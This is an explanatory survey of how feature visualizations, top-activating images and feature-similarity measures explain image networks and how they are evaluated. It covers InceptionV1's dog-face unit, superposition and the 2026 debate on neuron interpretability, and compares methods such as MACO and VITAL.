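# Evaluating feature visualization and feature similarity as explanations of neural networks

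## What feature visualization, feature similarity and attribution explain

Feature visualization synthesizes images that strongly activate one part of a trained neural network. A person then looks at the images and tries to work out what that part responds to. Researchers usually show them alongside the part's top-activating images, which are the real photographs in a dataset that activate it most. Feature-similarity measures compare two layers, or two whole networks, to find out whether both represent the same things. An attribution map explains a single prediction by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to one output. All of this evidence is easy to misread, and there is now a body of research on how to test it.

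### From pixels to a dog's face

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. An image network turns that grid into a label through a stack of layers. In a convolutional network, the kind most of the early work studied, a neuron in the first layer takes a small patch of the photograph as input. It multiplies each number in the patch by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, u(x) = ReLU(w·x + b), where x is the patch, w the weights and b the constant. Copies of the neuron apply the same weights at every position in the image, and together they form a channel. Each later layer does the same arithmetic on the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer has one output per class.

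A unit is the part of a network that a researcher has chosen to study, in practice one neuron or one channel. Researchers use the word for both, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Don't trust your eyes*.

Much of what people know about units comes from InceptionV1, a Google image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, spent thousands of hours studying its neurons. They found edge and curve detectors in the early layers and, in later layers, a unit that responds to dogs' heads. Earlier units for eyes, snout, fur and tongue feed into it. Across three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each suppresses the other through negative weights. A later unit takes positive input from both, so it responds to dogs' heads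 facing either way. This dog-face unit is the example for most of what follows.

The activations of all the neurons in a layer form a vector, and the layer's representation is the collection of these vectors over a set of inputs. A direction is a weighted combination of the layer's neurons. A single neuron is the direction in which every other neuron has zero weight. Directions matter because a feature (a property of the input that the network responds to, such as floppy ears) may not correspond to a single neuron. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah and colleagues added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron and got an image of a black and white mosaic. They also tried random directions, which often seemed meaningful, though less often than single neurons.

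### Units that respond to several things

The dog-face unit responds to left-facing and right-facing heads, which look different but are examples of one concept. Another unit, in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues called such units polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated properties, and said explicitly that this one was not detecting something cats and cars share. Polysemantic units make a network much harder to understand, because a single connection between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

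Their explanation was superposition. One layer of InceptionV1 has a car unit that takes input from wheel detectors at the bottom of its receptive field and car-window detectors at the top. In the next layer, the car feature seemed to spread over several units that mostly detect dogs. The proposed reason was that sharing units lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons. A layer with n neurons has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same photograph.

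If that is right, looking at neurons one at a time is the wrong way to take a network apart, and a researcher needs some way to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Say the layer has 500 neurons and the dictionary 10,000 entries, each of them a direction. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes 10,000 feature values, f = ReLU(Ax + a), and then rebuilds the vector from them as x̂ = Bf + c. In a common version, training picks the matrices A and B and the constants a and c to minimize

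‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared term penalizes a bad reconstruction, the sum penalizes the use of many features at once, and λ sets the relative weight of the two penalties. This is meant to give "car" and "dog face" separate entries in the dictionary. The formula doesn't guarantee that an entry will mean anything to a person, and the explanation omits whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

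In 2026, researchers disputed whether networks need this untangling. That October, Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the original InceptionV1 studies and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed as a working hypothesis that the field had misread its founding examples. The superposition account requires a later neuron to recover the car feature from the dog units. According to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, no neuron does this, and nobody seems to have published a second circuit of that kind. With newer architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata now thinks the unit for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share, according to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The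 report also quotes sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

Results on language models point in a similar direction. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, meaning roughly that explaining the model's behaviour takes no more neurons than features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons responds to mentions of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords,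 and also to mentions of the Gospel writer John. It is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but all it adds to the output is the word "John". This is good evidence that a list of inputs can make a unit look more muddled than it is, but it comes from language models and does not settle what the cat-and-car unit in InceptionV1 is doing.

That disagreement illustrates the general problem of evaluation. In 2020 Olah and colleagues saw eyes, whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts in synthesized images, "not some subtle shared feature". Six years later one of them decided that there was a shared feature. Images of cats and cars fit both descriptions, so choosing between them requires a different kind of test, such as drawings of V shapes with no cat or car in them.

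### One unit, three questions

Explanations differ in scope. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call an explanation global if it covers a model and its logic as a whole, and local if it covers an individual decision. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, add a semi-local kind, which covers what the images of one class have in common. They give the example of a clinician who needs a local explanation to see the reasons for a particular patient's diagnosis. Feature visualization belongs with the global explanations, although it usually covers one unit rather than the whole model.

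A researcher who synthesizes an image for the dog-face unit wants to know what the unit responds to across all the photographs the network might receive. The result is one or more images that are not tied to any particular photograph.

When a network correctly labels a photograph of a terrier on a sofa, an attribution map shows which pixels raised the score for "terrier". Those pixels may be mostly on the dog's face or mostly on the sofa. If they are on the sofa, an image of what activates the dog-face unit would not have revealed it. The map applies only to this photograph, so it doesn't show which pixels would matter in another. A researcher can also compute a map for the dog-face unit's activation instead of the final label, which gives a local explanation of the same unit that feature visualization explains globally.

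Feature similarity can be used to test whether a second, separately trained network also has a dog-face feature. The researcher runs the same photographs through both networks and compares the activations. Two units whose activations rise and fall together may still detect different things. Olah and colleagues warned that a unit for fur texture and a unit for dogs' bodies could correlate highly and still be importantly different features, because fur and dogs often appear in the same photographs. They described their own evidence that networks share features as anecdotal. They had found curve detectors, and units that respond to a boundary between fine detail and blur, in four image classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). Those are simple features from early layers, and dog-face features may not be shared in the same way. Even a perfect similarity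 score would not identify the shared feature, which may be something nobody has a name for.

### Three standards for a good explanation

In 2020 Olah and colleagues complained that interpretability researchers did not agree on how to evaluate their results. Some wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed treating statements about a network like claims in natural science, which experiments can falsify. These preferences reflect different ideas of what an explanation is for.

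Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, whether or not people find it clear. Understanding is what people can learn from the explanation. Usefulness is whether it helps with a task, such as finding a fault. Google Research's 2015 blog post *Inceptionism* was an early argument that visualization is useful. It gives the example of a fork, which needs a handle and two to four tines but can be any shape or colour. A picture of what the network has learned about forks can help check that it learned the features that matter.

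An image can be easy to understand and still mislead people about what a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of unit 143 in a middle layer of InceptionV1, which responds mostly to fur texture. A single synthesized image shows a pair of eyes and some downward-curving edges, so people would probably think the unit responds to the top of a dog's head. But when Olah and colleagues synthesized several images at once and added a term that pushed them to differ, some had no eyes. The unit's top-activating images also included a spoon whose colour and texture happened to resemble dog fur.

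Geirhos and colleagues deliberately created an extreme mismatch between what a unit responds to and what its synthesized image shows. They added units to a network so that one unit responded to feathers in natural photographs while its image showed a donut. The same method could give a dog-face unit a donut image, which would be clear but unrelated to what the unit does on real photographs.

The opposite failure, an accurate explanation that nobody can understand, is more common. Synthesizing an image for the dog-face unit with no constraint on how the image looks produces mostly high-frequency noise. The noise activates the unit strongly, so it accurately reflects the network's arithmetic, but nobody can interpret it and photographs of dogs contain nothing like it.

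An explanation can be faithful and clear without being useful. Suppose the network labels every animal on a sofa as a dog. A faithful, clear image of the dog-face unit doesn't help explain the error when the fault is in another unit. A slightly wrong reading is also sometimes good enough. Someone who only wants to sort a layer's units into "animal" and "vehicle" can mistake unit 143 for a dog-head unit with little harm.

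People who are shown feature visualizations and asked to predict what a unit will do may fail because the image was obscure or because it was clear but misleading, and the score alone does not show which. Testing whether an image is faithful to the unit therefore requires checks that do not depend on a viewer's impressions. For their curve detectors, Olah and colleagues drew synthetic curves at many orientations and measured the responses, rotated real photographs until one unit stopped responding and its neighbour started, worked out the detection rule from the weights, and finally set the weights of a replacement by hand and got similar behaviour. They still allowed that the units might, in rare cases, also respond to something else. Some of these checks take much more work for a dog-face unit, though they suggest rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles.

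### From 2009 to the first controlled tests

In 2009, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the core idea of feature visualization, which is to keep the network's weights fixed and change the input step by step to increase a unit's activation. In 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman did this for the classes of a large image classifier. The same paper used gradients to mark the pixels that mattered most in a given photograph, so it is an early source for both visualization and attribution. By 2017, *Feature Visualization* described the two as separate threads of research and collected the techniques that make synthesized images legible. According to Geirhos and colleagues, progress up to then had largely meant making the images more intuitively appealing. Controlled tests on people began around 2020 with experiments by Gale and colleagues and by Borowski and colleagues, followed by Zimmermann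 and colleagues in 2021. Geirhos and colleagues, who include Zimmermann, sum up the results by saying that the images seem to carry some information but people often struggle to make sense of them.

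## Producing the images

### Choosing a target

To make a feature visualization, the researcher first chooses a number to maximize. For the dog-face unit, it could be the activation of a single neuron at one position in the image, or the average activation of the whole channel. With a single neuron, only the patch of the image that feeds into the neuron changes, and the rest stays noise. With a channel, every extra dog's face raises the average, so the picture tends to fill up with copies. *Feature Visualization* maximizes a channel for most of its images. It also describes the DeepDream objective, which is the sum of the squared activations of every neuron in a layer. Maximizing it gives an impression of the layer but doesn't show what any particular unit responds to.

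Optimizing an image to maximize the probability of a class can make it look less like other classes instead of more like that one. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class (the logit) and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). Suppose there are just two classes, terrier and cat, and both logits are 2. Lowering the cat logit to −3 raises the probability of "terrier" from 50% to 99%, although the image has become no more like a terrier. Maximizing the terrier logit avoids this problem. Chris Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by maximizing logits, but they weren't sure that avoiding this problem was the reason. The softmax may simply make optimization harder.

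Researchers can also target a sparse autoencoder feature by attaching the autoencoder to its layer and maximizing one feature value instead of one activation. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) did this for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. For the feature most active on photographs of golf balls, the image changed from noise to vague circles and then to objects with a golf ball's texture. Feature values in this autoencoder can be negative, so the sign of the target matters.

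The researcher can also start from a concept, such as "dog", and look for its direction. The usual method is to train a linear classifier, or probe, to distinguish the layer's activations on photographs with dogs from those on photographs without them. The probe's weights v are the direction, and the target is v·x, where x is the layer's activation vector. But the probe may have learned something that often appears with dogs instead. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts in the network ResNet50. For each concept, they collected photographs without it that the probe had wrongly accepted, and used those as positive examples to train a second probe. Although the second probes were trained without any examples of the concept, they detected it with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two directions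 had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". So an image for the "dog" direction might show a lawn and a lead. The image would accurately represent the direction, and would help the researcher see that the label "dog" may be misleading.

### Are neurons good enough?

For several years researchers had a good reason to prefer learned features to neurons. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding because so many neurons are polysemantic. Work from late 2026 weakens that reason.

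Cammarata trained the improved InceptionV1, whose last layer became almost entirely interpretable, and also versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition were the explanation, the small versions should have mixed unrelated things. Cammarata also reports preliminary audits of a language model, Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations the auditor counts and on what counts as one thing. Feature visualization of a neuron with two poles should therefore include two images, one that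 maximizes the activation and one that minimizes it.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each time it processed text, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one that clearly dominated, though some were polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

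In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) tested how far the sparsity result extends. The group measured how many neurons each of 23 open language models needs per token (a word or piece of a word) to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group had not yet tested the 90% figure. Its result is compatible with most neurons being clean, but it means a researcher could look at a great many clean neurons and still miss most of what goes into one prediction.

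This makes a neuron a sensible first target. It needs no second network, so there is no reconstruction error, and Arora and colleagues found no loss of sparsity compared with autoencoder features. But apart from Cammarata's retrained networks, the evidence comes from language models. Cammarata also found that InceptionV1's original design still produces messy late layers when retrained, so anyone studying an older image network should expect some units to need more than one picture.

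### Gradient ascent and its noise

Once there is a target, the procedure is short. The network's weights stay frozen. If f(x) is the target's activation on image x, the researcher looks for

x* = arg max f(x)

by starting from random noise and repeating the update

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

Each entry of the gradient ∂f/∂x is the rate at which the activation changes with one colour value of one pixel. The step size η sets how far the image moves at each step. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) used 1,000 steps for every image in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. In general, f has many local peaks, so a different starting image can lead to a different result.

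On its own, this produces the high-frequency noise mentioned earlier. Part of the cause is how convolutional networks shrink an image. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time reads every second pixel in a row twice and the others once. During backpropagation, the gradient adds up one contribution per reading, which creates a checkerboard pattern, and each update adds some of that pattern to the image. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important part of the explanation and says that nobody fully understands the rest. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that networks are sensitive to tiny high-frequency changes, which natural photographs mostly lack. Adversarial examples, images with imperceptible changes that make a classifier fail, exploit the same sensitivity. With enough steps, some of what the unit detects usually appears as well, but the noise dominates.

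### Penalties

The oldest remedy is to penalize unnatural images. The ascent then maximizes f(x) − λR(x), where R measures how unnatural the image is and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty's effect on the image is easy to work out for a toy unit.

In a simplified case, an image has only two ingredients, broad shading of strength a and fine stripes of strength b, and a unit has activation 3a + 4b. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so plain gradient ascent increases both ingredients forever. If the researcher subtracts ½(a² + b²) from the activation, the gradient becomes (3 − a, 4 − b), and the ascent stops at (3, 4). The resulting image contains shading and stripes in a 3 to 4 ratio, the same as the unit's weights.

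To discourage fine detail, the researcher could subtract ½(a² + 4b²) instead. The gradient is then (3 − a, 4 − 4b), and the ascent stops at (3, 1), which gives a picture that is mostly shading. The unit is the same, but the penalty has reversed which ingredient dominates, and anyone who saw only this picture would conclude that the unit responds mainly to shading.

Penalties used in practice work in much the same way. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after every step in effect penalises high frequencies more than low ones. Both remove noise, but also edges and other genuine fine detail, which for a dog-face unit might include whiskers and fur. A bilateral filter, which blurs smooth areas and spares strong edges, reduces this loss a little.

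### Random transformations and the Fourier basis

Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that the ascent maximizes the average activation over many versions of it. The ascent then no longer favors noise that activates the unit only when every pixel is exactly in place. This biases the image towards features that survive the transformations. If the image has to activate the unit when rotated by 15 degrees either way, it can't show that the unit responds only to upright faces. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, note that deeper networks need more and stronger transformations. The older method needed at least a dozen for networks like VGG, and they found that no number was enough for modern architectures.

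The recipe in *Feature Visualization* also changes what the ascent adjusts. Instead of pixels, it adjusts the image's Fourier coefficients, which give the strength and position of waves of every frequency. With z for the coefficients, w for a scale factor that is larger at low frequencies and F⁻¹ for the inverse Fourier transform, the image is

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. A similar change of coordinates separates colours that usually vary together in photographs.

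Unlike adding a penalty, changing coordinates leaves the peaks where they were. In the toy example, if b = v/2 and the ascent adjusts v instead of b, the first step from zero adds shading and stripes in the ratio 3 to 1, the same ratio the harsher penalty ends with. The stripes grow more slowly at first, but with the mild penalty ½(a² + b²) the ascent still ends at (3, 4). So the number of steps alone can change whether shading or stripes dominate the picture. In a real network with many peaks, the change of coordinates can also determine which peak the ascent reaches.

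### Several pictures of one unit

When a unit responds to different-looking things, one image can show only some of them. In 2016, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune tried to solve this problem with multifaceted feature visualization. They searched the dataset for varied images and started a separate ascent from each, hoping each would reveal a different facet of the unit. According to *Feature Visualization*, this had limited success.

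Olah and colleagues instead optimized several images together, as they did for the fur-texture unit 143. For each image they computed a Gram matrix, Gᵢⱼ = Σ Lᵢ(x, y) Lⱼ(x, y), where Lᵢ(x, y) is the activation of channel i at position (x, y) and the sum runs over all positions. The matrix records which channels are active together, regardless of where in the image. They treated each matrix as a long vector and added to the objective

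C = −Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b)

which is highest when the images have dissimilar matrices. For one unit in InceptionV1 this produced several types of ball. For another it produced cats, foxes and cars, which a single image had not shown.

Requiring the images to differ can add unrelated details, such as eyes, just to distinguish one image from the others. It also doesn't separate a unit's inputs as a person would, for example by putting footballs in one image and golf balls in another. A researcher could also sample from a whole distribution of images instead of looking for a few maxima.

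### MACO and generative priors

When Fel and colleagues applied the older Fourier recipe to a vision transformer, the images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do, which they had not seen with older networks such as VGG. Their method, MACO, prevents this excess entirely by fixing the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients. Each coefficient z = re^(iφ) has a magnitude r, the strength of its wave, and a phase φ, the wave's position. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and lets the ascent change only the phases, on the grounds that people recognize objects mainly by phase. It needs no penalty weight and only two random transformations, added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

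The drawback is that every picture has the same amount of detail at each frequency. The image for a unit that detects clear sky gets as much fine texture as the image for a unit that detects woven cloth, and gradient ascent can only rearrange that texture. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal some of the features a model uses, including spurious ones.

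They also measured how much the constraints reduce activation. On a vision transformer called FlexiViT, MACO's images reached an average logit of about 5. Removing the random crops raised the logit to 8.2, and removing the noise as well raised it to 11.7, but the images became less like real photographs. The image a unit responds to most is therefore different from the natural-looking image it responds to most, and most published feature visualizations show the second kind.

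MACO also averages the pixel gradients over the ascent and uses the result as a transparency mask, which fades out the parts of the image that received little gradient. The mask changes what a viewer looks at without affecting the ascent.

The strongest constraint is a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. The ascent adjusts the generator's input, so every image it can produce looks more or less like a photograph. These are the most realistic visualizations, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. If a unit responds only to fur, a generator trained on photographs may well add a whole dog, because fur in photographs usually appears on one. Fel and colleagues avoided learned generators for this reason.

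### VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes an image that produces activations in the network similar to those of real images, instead of maximizing the activation.

The method begins with about 50 reference images. For an output class, these are random training photographs of that class. For an inner unit, the method cuts the training photographs into patches, ranks the patches by the unit's average activation and keeps the top 50, with no two from the same photograph. It then runs the references through the network and records the activations of every channel in several layers. For each reference, it sorts the activations within each channel from lowest to highest, ignoring their positions. It then averages each channel's sorted lists over the references.

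The synthetic image starts as noise and goes through the same layers. The target for its lowest activation in a channel is the lowest value on the averaged list, the target for its second-lowest activation is the second-lowest value, and so on. The loss is the mean squared difference between activations and targets. For example, if a channel has four positions with activations (9, 0, 8, 7) on the synthetic image, and the averaged list is (0, 1, 2, 9), then the targets are (9, 0, 2, 1) and the loss is (0 + 0 + 36 + 36)/4 = 18. The gradient leaves the strongest response alone and pushes the other two strong responses down. This is why VITAL avoids the repeated dog faces that maximizing a channel tends to produce.

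For inner units, plain matching can also add unrelated features to the image. Photographs of animals often contain grass, so the patches that activate an ear detector may also activate a grass channel, and grass would then appear in the result. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that starts from the unit and works backwards, dividing its activation among the earlier neurons according to their contributions. The grass channel scores near zero, so it has little effect on the matching. For output classes, this weighting can remove details that people expect. It reduced the image for the mushroom class "agaric" to the cap and the colour of its spores. That image may be closer to what the network uses, but people find a mushroom with a stem easier to recognize.

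In tests by Görgün and colleagues, people and a separate classifier both did better with VITAL's images than with MACO's. But VITAL is still limited by its reference images. When the researchers chose these at random instead of using guided selection, the results lost coherence, and adding 5, 10 and then 20 images from outside the class made the results steadily worse. If a unit responds to something that never appears in the dataset, VITAL's images are unlikely to show it. Because the matching ignores position, the images can also get local structure wrong, as happened with a Persian cat. Complex scenes, such as an ambulance, also came out poorly.

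Relying on references helps with polysemantic units, though. Görgün and colleagues clustered the patches that strongly activated a channel and made an image from each cluster. They found that one ResNet50 channel responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, which MACO had blended into a single image.

### Top-activating images

VITAL's first step, finding the images that most activate a unit, is already a kind of explanation and takes little compute. A researcher runs the dataset through the network once, stores the unit's highest or average activation for each photograph, and sorts the photographs by that value. This requires no gradients and no penalty tuning. Cropping each photograph to the region that activated the unit makes the result easier to read, and allowing only one crop per photograph prevents near-duplicates.

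Real photographs are naturally varied. In Flovik's network, the top images for one autoencoder feature included churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps, which suggested that it responded to towers. Photographs also let the researcher see what activates a unit below its maximum. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues repeat an earlier recommendation to show images from several points in the activation range, because the extremes may be unrepresentative. A dog-face unit whose top nine photographs are all terriers may respond at half strength to foxes, and activations at half strength may be much more common in use.

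However, if every dog in the top nine photographs wears a collar, the photographs alone don't show whether the collar matters. Synthesis can help, since the ascent favors adding a collar only if that raises the activation. The dataset also limits what the researcher can find. Tigges and colleagues gave a language model written descriptions of neurons in Qwen and had it write text to activate them. Some of that text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. If image units behave similarly, the top-activating photographs in a dataset may not be the images that activate a unit most strongly.

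### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a vector, or token. The transformer has no channels in the convolutional sense. Zhu and Cangelosi take the same entry of every token's vector at a given layer, combine the values, and maximize the result. Flovik trains an autoencoder on a single extra token that gathers information about the whole image, so a target there has no position in the image.

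Tigges and colleagues use "neuron" for a unit inside the transformer's MLP blocks, which apply ordinary neurons to each token separately. Zhu and Cangelosi target entries of the vector that one layer passes to the next, which many blocks read from and write to. The 2026 findings are about MLP neurons, so a messy image for an entry of the passed-on vector is not evidence against them.

Zhu and Cangelosi also got more diffuse images from a transformer than from three convolutional networks, with less clear boundaries between objects. They attribute this to attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on every other token in the image. Görgün and colleagues matched activations at the patch-embedding layer and selected later layers, but one of their transformers still gave unclear images for some classes, such as scorpion and water snake. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the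 networks themselves and how much to using methods that researchers developed for convolutional networks.

### What to write down

Two researchers can make very different pictures of the same unit, so an image without its settings is weak evidence. These are the settings behind three of the methods:

| | Zhu and Cangelosi | Fel and colleagues (MACO) | Görgün and colleagues (VITAL) |
|---|---|---|---|
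| What the optimizer changes | All Fourier coefficients | Phases only | The image directly |
| Random transformations | Shifts, scaling, rotation | Noise of up to ±0.1; crops averaging 25% of the image | Small shifts |
| Penalties | None | None | Total variation and overall size, each weighted 3 × 10⁻⁶ for inner units |
| Optimizer | Gradient ascent, 1,000 steps | NAdam, step size 1.0, 256 steps | Adam, step size 1.0 |
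| Information from real images | None | Average magnitude spectrum | 50 references per target |

An evaluator also needs the exact target: the network and its weights, the layer, the unit's number, whether the activation is from before or after ReLU, and how the method combined positions or tokens. The record should include image size too. When Görgün and colleagues ran MACO at 1,024 pixels instead of 224, they found the pictures easier to read, but ResNet50 assigned fewer of them to the intended class. For top-activating images, the record should give the dataset, the cropping rule, and the part of the activation range the images come from.

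The starting noise and the number of attempts are easy to leave out of a write-up. Researchers usually tune these methods by looking at the results, and someone who tries 30 settings and publishes the clearest picture has selected for clarity, perhaps at the expense of faithfulness. Reporting the final image's activation next to the highest activation on a real photograph takes little extra work and at least shows whether the image activates the unit.

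## Checking the images by computer

The automatic check that takes the least computation is to compare a feature visualization's activation with the highest activation on a real photograph. Other checks take more because they need many images, a second model, or activations from every layer. Making the images can be the slowest step. VITAL takes about 40 seconds per class image, according to Görgün and colleagues, so making three images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, one after another, would take about 33 hours.

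### Activation

If the dog-face unit reaches an activation of 12 on the best photographs but only 4 on the synthesized image, the image lacks something the unit responds to, probably because a constraint kept it out. A high activation is less informative, because the noise-like images made by optimizing without constraints also produce high activations.

Geirhos and colleagues found that visualizations usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do. The difference was smaller in a ResNet50 with adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network). Some of its units responded slightly more to certain photographs than to the visualizations.

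Görgün and colleagues got a different result for 90 inner units of an ordinary ResNet50. They compared synthesized images with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most, and reported the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen synthesized image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph from that set. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.26 for MACO and 0.31 for the older Fourier recipe. MACO and the Fourier recipe try to maximize activation, yet their images usually activated the units less than the photographs did. VITAL only matches activations to those of real images, and its images activated the units more than the photographs did slightly over half the time.

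The settings probably explain part of this. Görgün and colleagues ran the Fourier recipe with MACO's random noise and small crops. When Fel and colleagues removed the random transformations from their own version of the recipe, the average logit on FlexiViT rose from 3.2 to 12.4. A comparison with photographs therefore depends on the settings as much as on the method. It also depends on the choice of photographs, because the top 50 are much harder to beat than 50 random ones.

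### IntActEval

In *IntActEval*, Gathers, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) use activation to score a whole method. They run each method for 250 steps from random noise and put the image from each step back through the network. The score is the area under the curve of activation against step number.

The area under the activation curve depends on how fast the activation rises as well as on its final value. Suppose one method's activation climbs steadily to 10 over 50 steps and another's over 200, and both then stay there. Over 250 steps, the areas are 2,250 and 1,500, although the final images activate the network equally.

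Gathers and colleagues compared five methods on seven convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-pixel images in ten classes. Gradient ascent with added random noise scored highest on five networks, and plain gradient ascent scored highest on the other two. These top-scoring methods also produced the noisiest images. Shifting and rotating the image scored lower, as did penalizing high frequencies, and combining the transformations with the penalty ranked worst overall.

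This result follows largely from the definition. Gathers and colleagues define a faithful visualization as one that truly maximizes the activation, and the remedies that scored badly all restrict the ascent. By the same definition, they count top-activating photographs as less faithful, because photographs cannot reach such high activations. But researchers usually want to explain how the network processes inputs like photographs.

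The scores don't establish their other inference, that the networks learned to use noise when making decisions. Noise can raise an activation without affecting how the network classifies photographs, which contain little of it. The experiment also targeted the average activation of the whole last convolutional layer, so it didn't test whether an image shows what a particular unit responds to.

Adversarial training made no statistically significant difference to the scores, but it made the images look more plausible. Gathers and colleagues therefore recommend plain gradient ascent on adversarially trained networks. Whatever the definition, this finding is useful to a researcher who can choose the network, but not to one who has to explain a network already in use.

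### Classification by the studied network

For a class output, the researcher can run the finished image back through the network and check whether it gets the right label. An image made to maximize the "terrier" logit can fail this test because the ascent does nothing to keep the other logits down. Görgün and colleagues show a MACO image for "Maltese dog" that ResNet50 labelled a silky terrier with 41% probability, with "coral reef" second at 20%.

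They made three images for each ImageNet class and compared several methods. Two of these are new here. DeepInversion raises the class score while matching stored statistics of the network's activations, and Plug-In Inversion relies on random transformations. These are the results for ResNet50, together with two measures explained below:

| | Classified correctly by ResNet50 | Recognized by CLIP | FID (lower is better) |
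|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 100% (by selection) | 69.1% | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 58.8 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 35.8 |
| Plug-In Inversion | 100% | 17.5% | 241.5 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 360.7 |
| Fourier recipe | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422.4 |

Low accuracy is a clear warning. If ResNet50 assigns most of MACO's images to other classes, those images contain much that ResNet50 associates with other classes. High accuracy proves much less. Plug-In Inversion scored 100% on all five networks in the comparison, but a separate model recognized only 2% of its images for ConvNeXt, one of the five.

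Accuracy can also stay high when a method is damaged. Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to VITAL's 50 reference images, and ResNet50 still classified 99.9% of the resulting images correctly. The share that the separate model recognized fell from 66.6% to 47.3%.

MACO did much better in tests by its own developers. Fel and colleagues made 500 images for a related network, ResNet50V2, and six other classifiers labelled between 82% and 97% of them correctly. In the comparison by Görgün and colleagues, even the network that the images were made for labelled only 29.4% correctly. The two studies differ in the network, the image size and the optimizer. Larger images don't seem to explain the gap, because MACO's accuracy in the later study was only 2.1% at 1,024 pixels. Whatever the cause, a method's score in a rival's comparison should be treated with some caution.

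### Recognition by a separate model

CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions. It turns images and text into vectors, and an image and text that match get similar vectors. To test a visualization, Görgün and colleagues put each class name into 80 phrases such as "a photo of a terrier" and averaged the phrases' vectors to get one vector per class. The visualization counts as recognized if the correct class's vector is the nearest of the 1,000 to its own.

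This check catches images that only the studied network recognizes. On ResNet50, CLIP recognized 66.6% of VITAL's images, close to the 69.1% for real photographs. VITAL scored much higher than MACO on all five networks. The gap was smallest on the vision transformer ViT-L-32, where CLIP recognized 56.0% of VITAL's images and 17.5% of MACO's.

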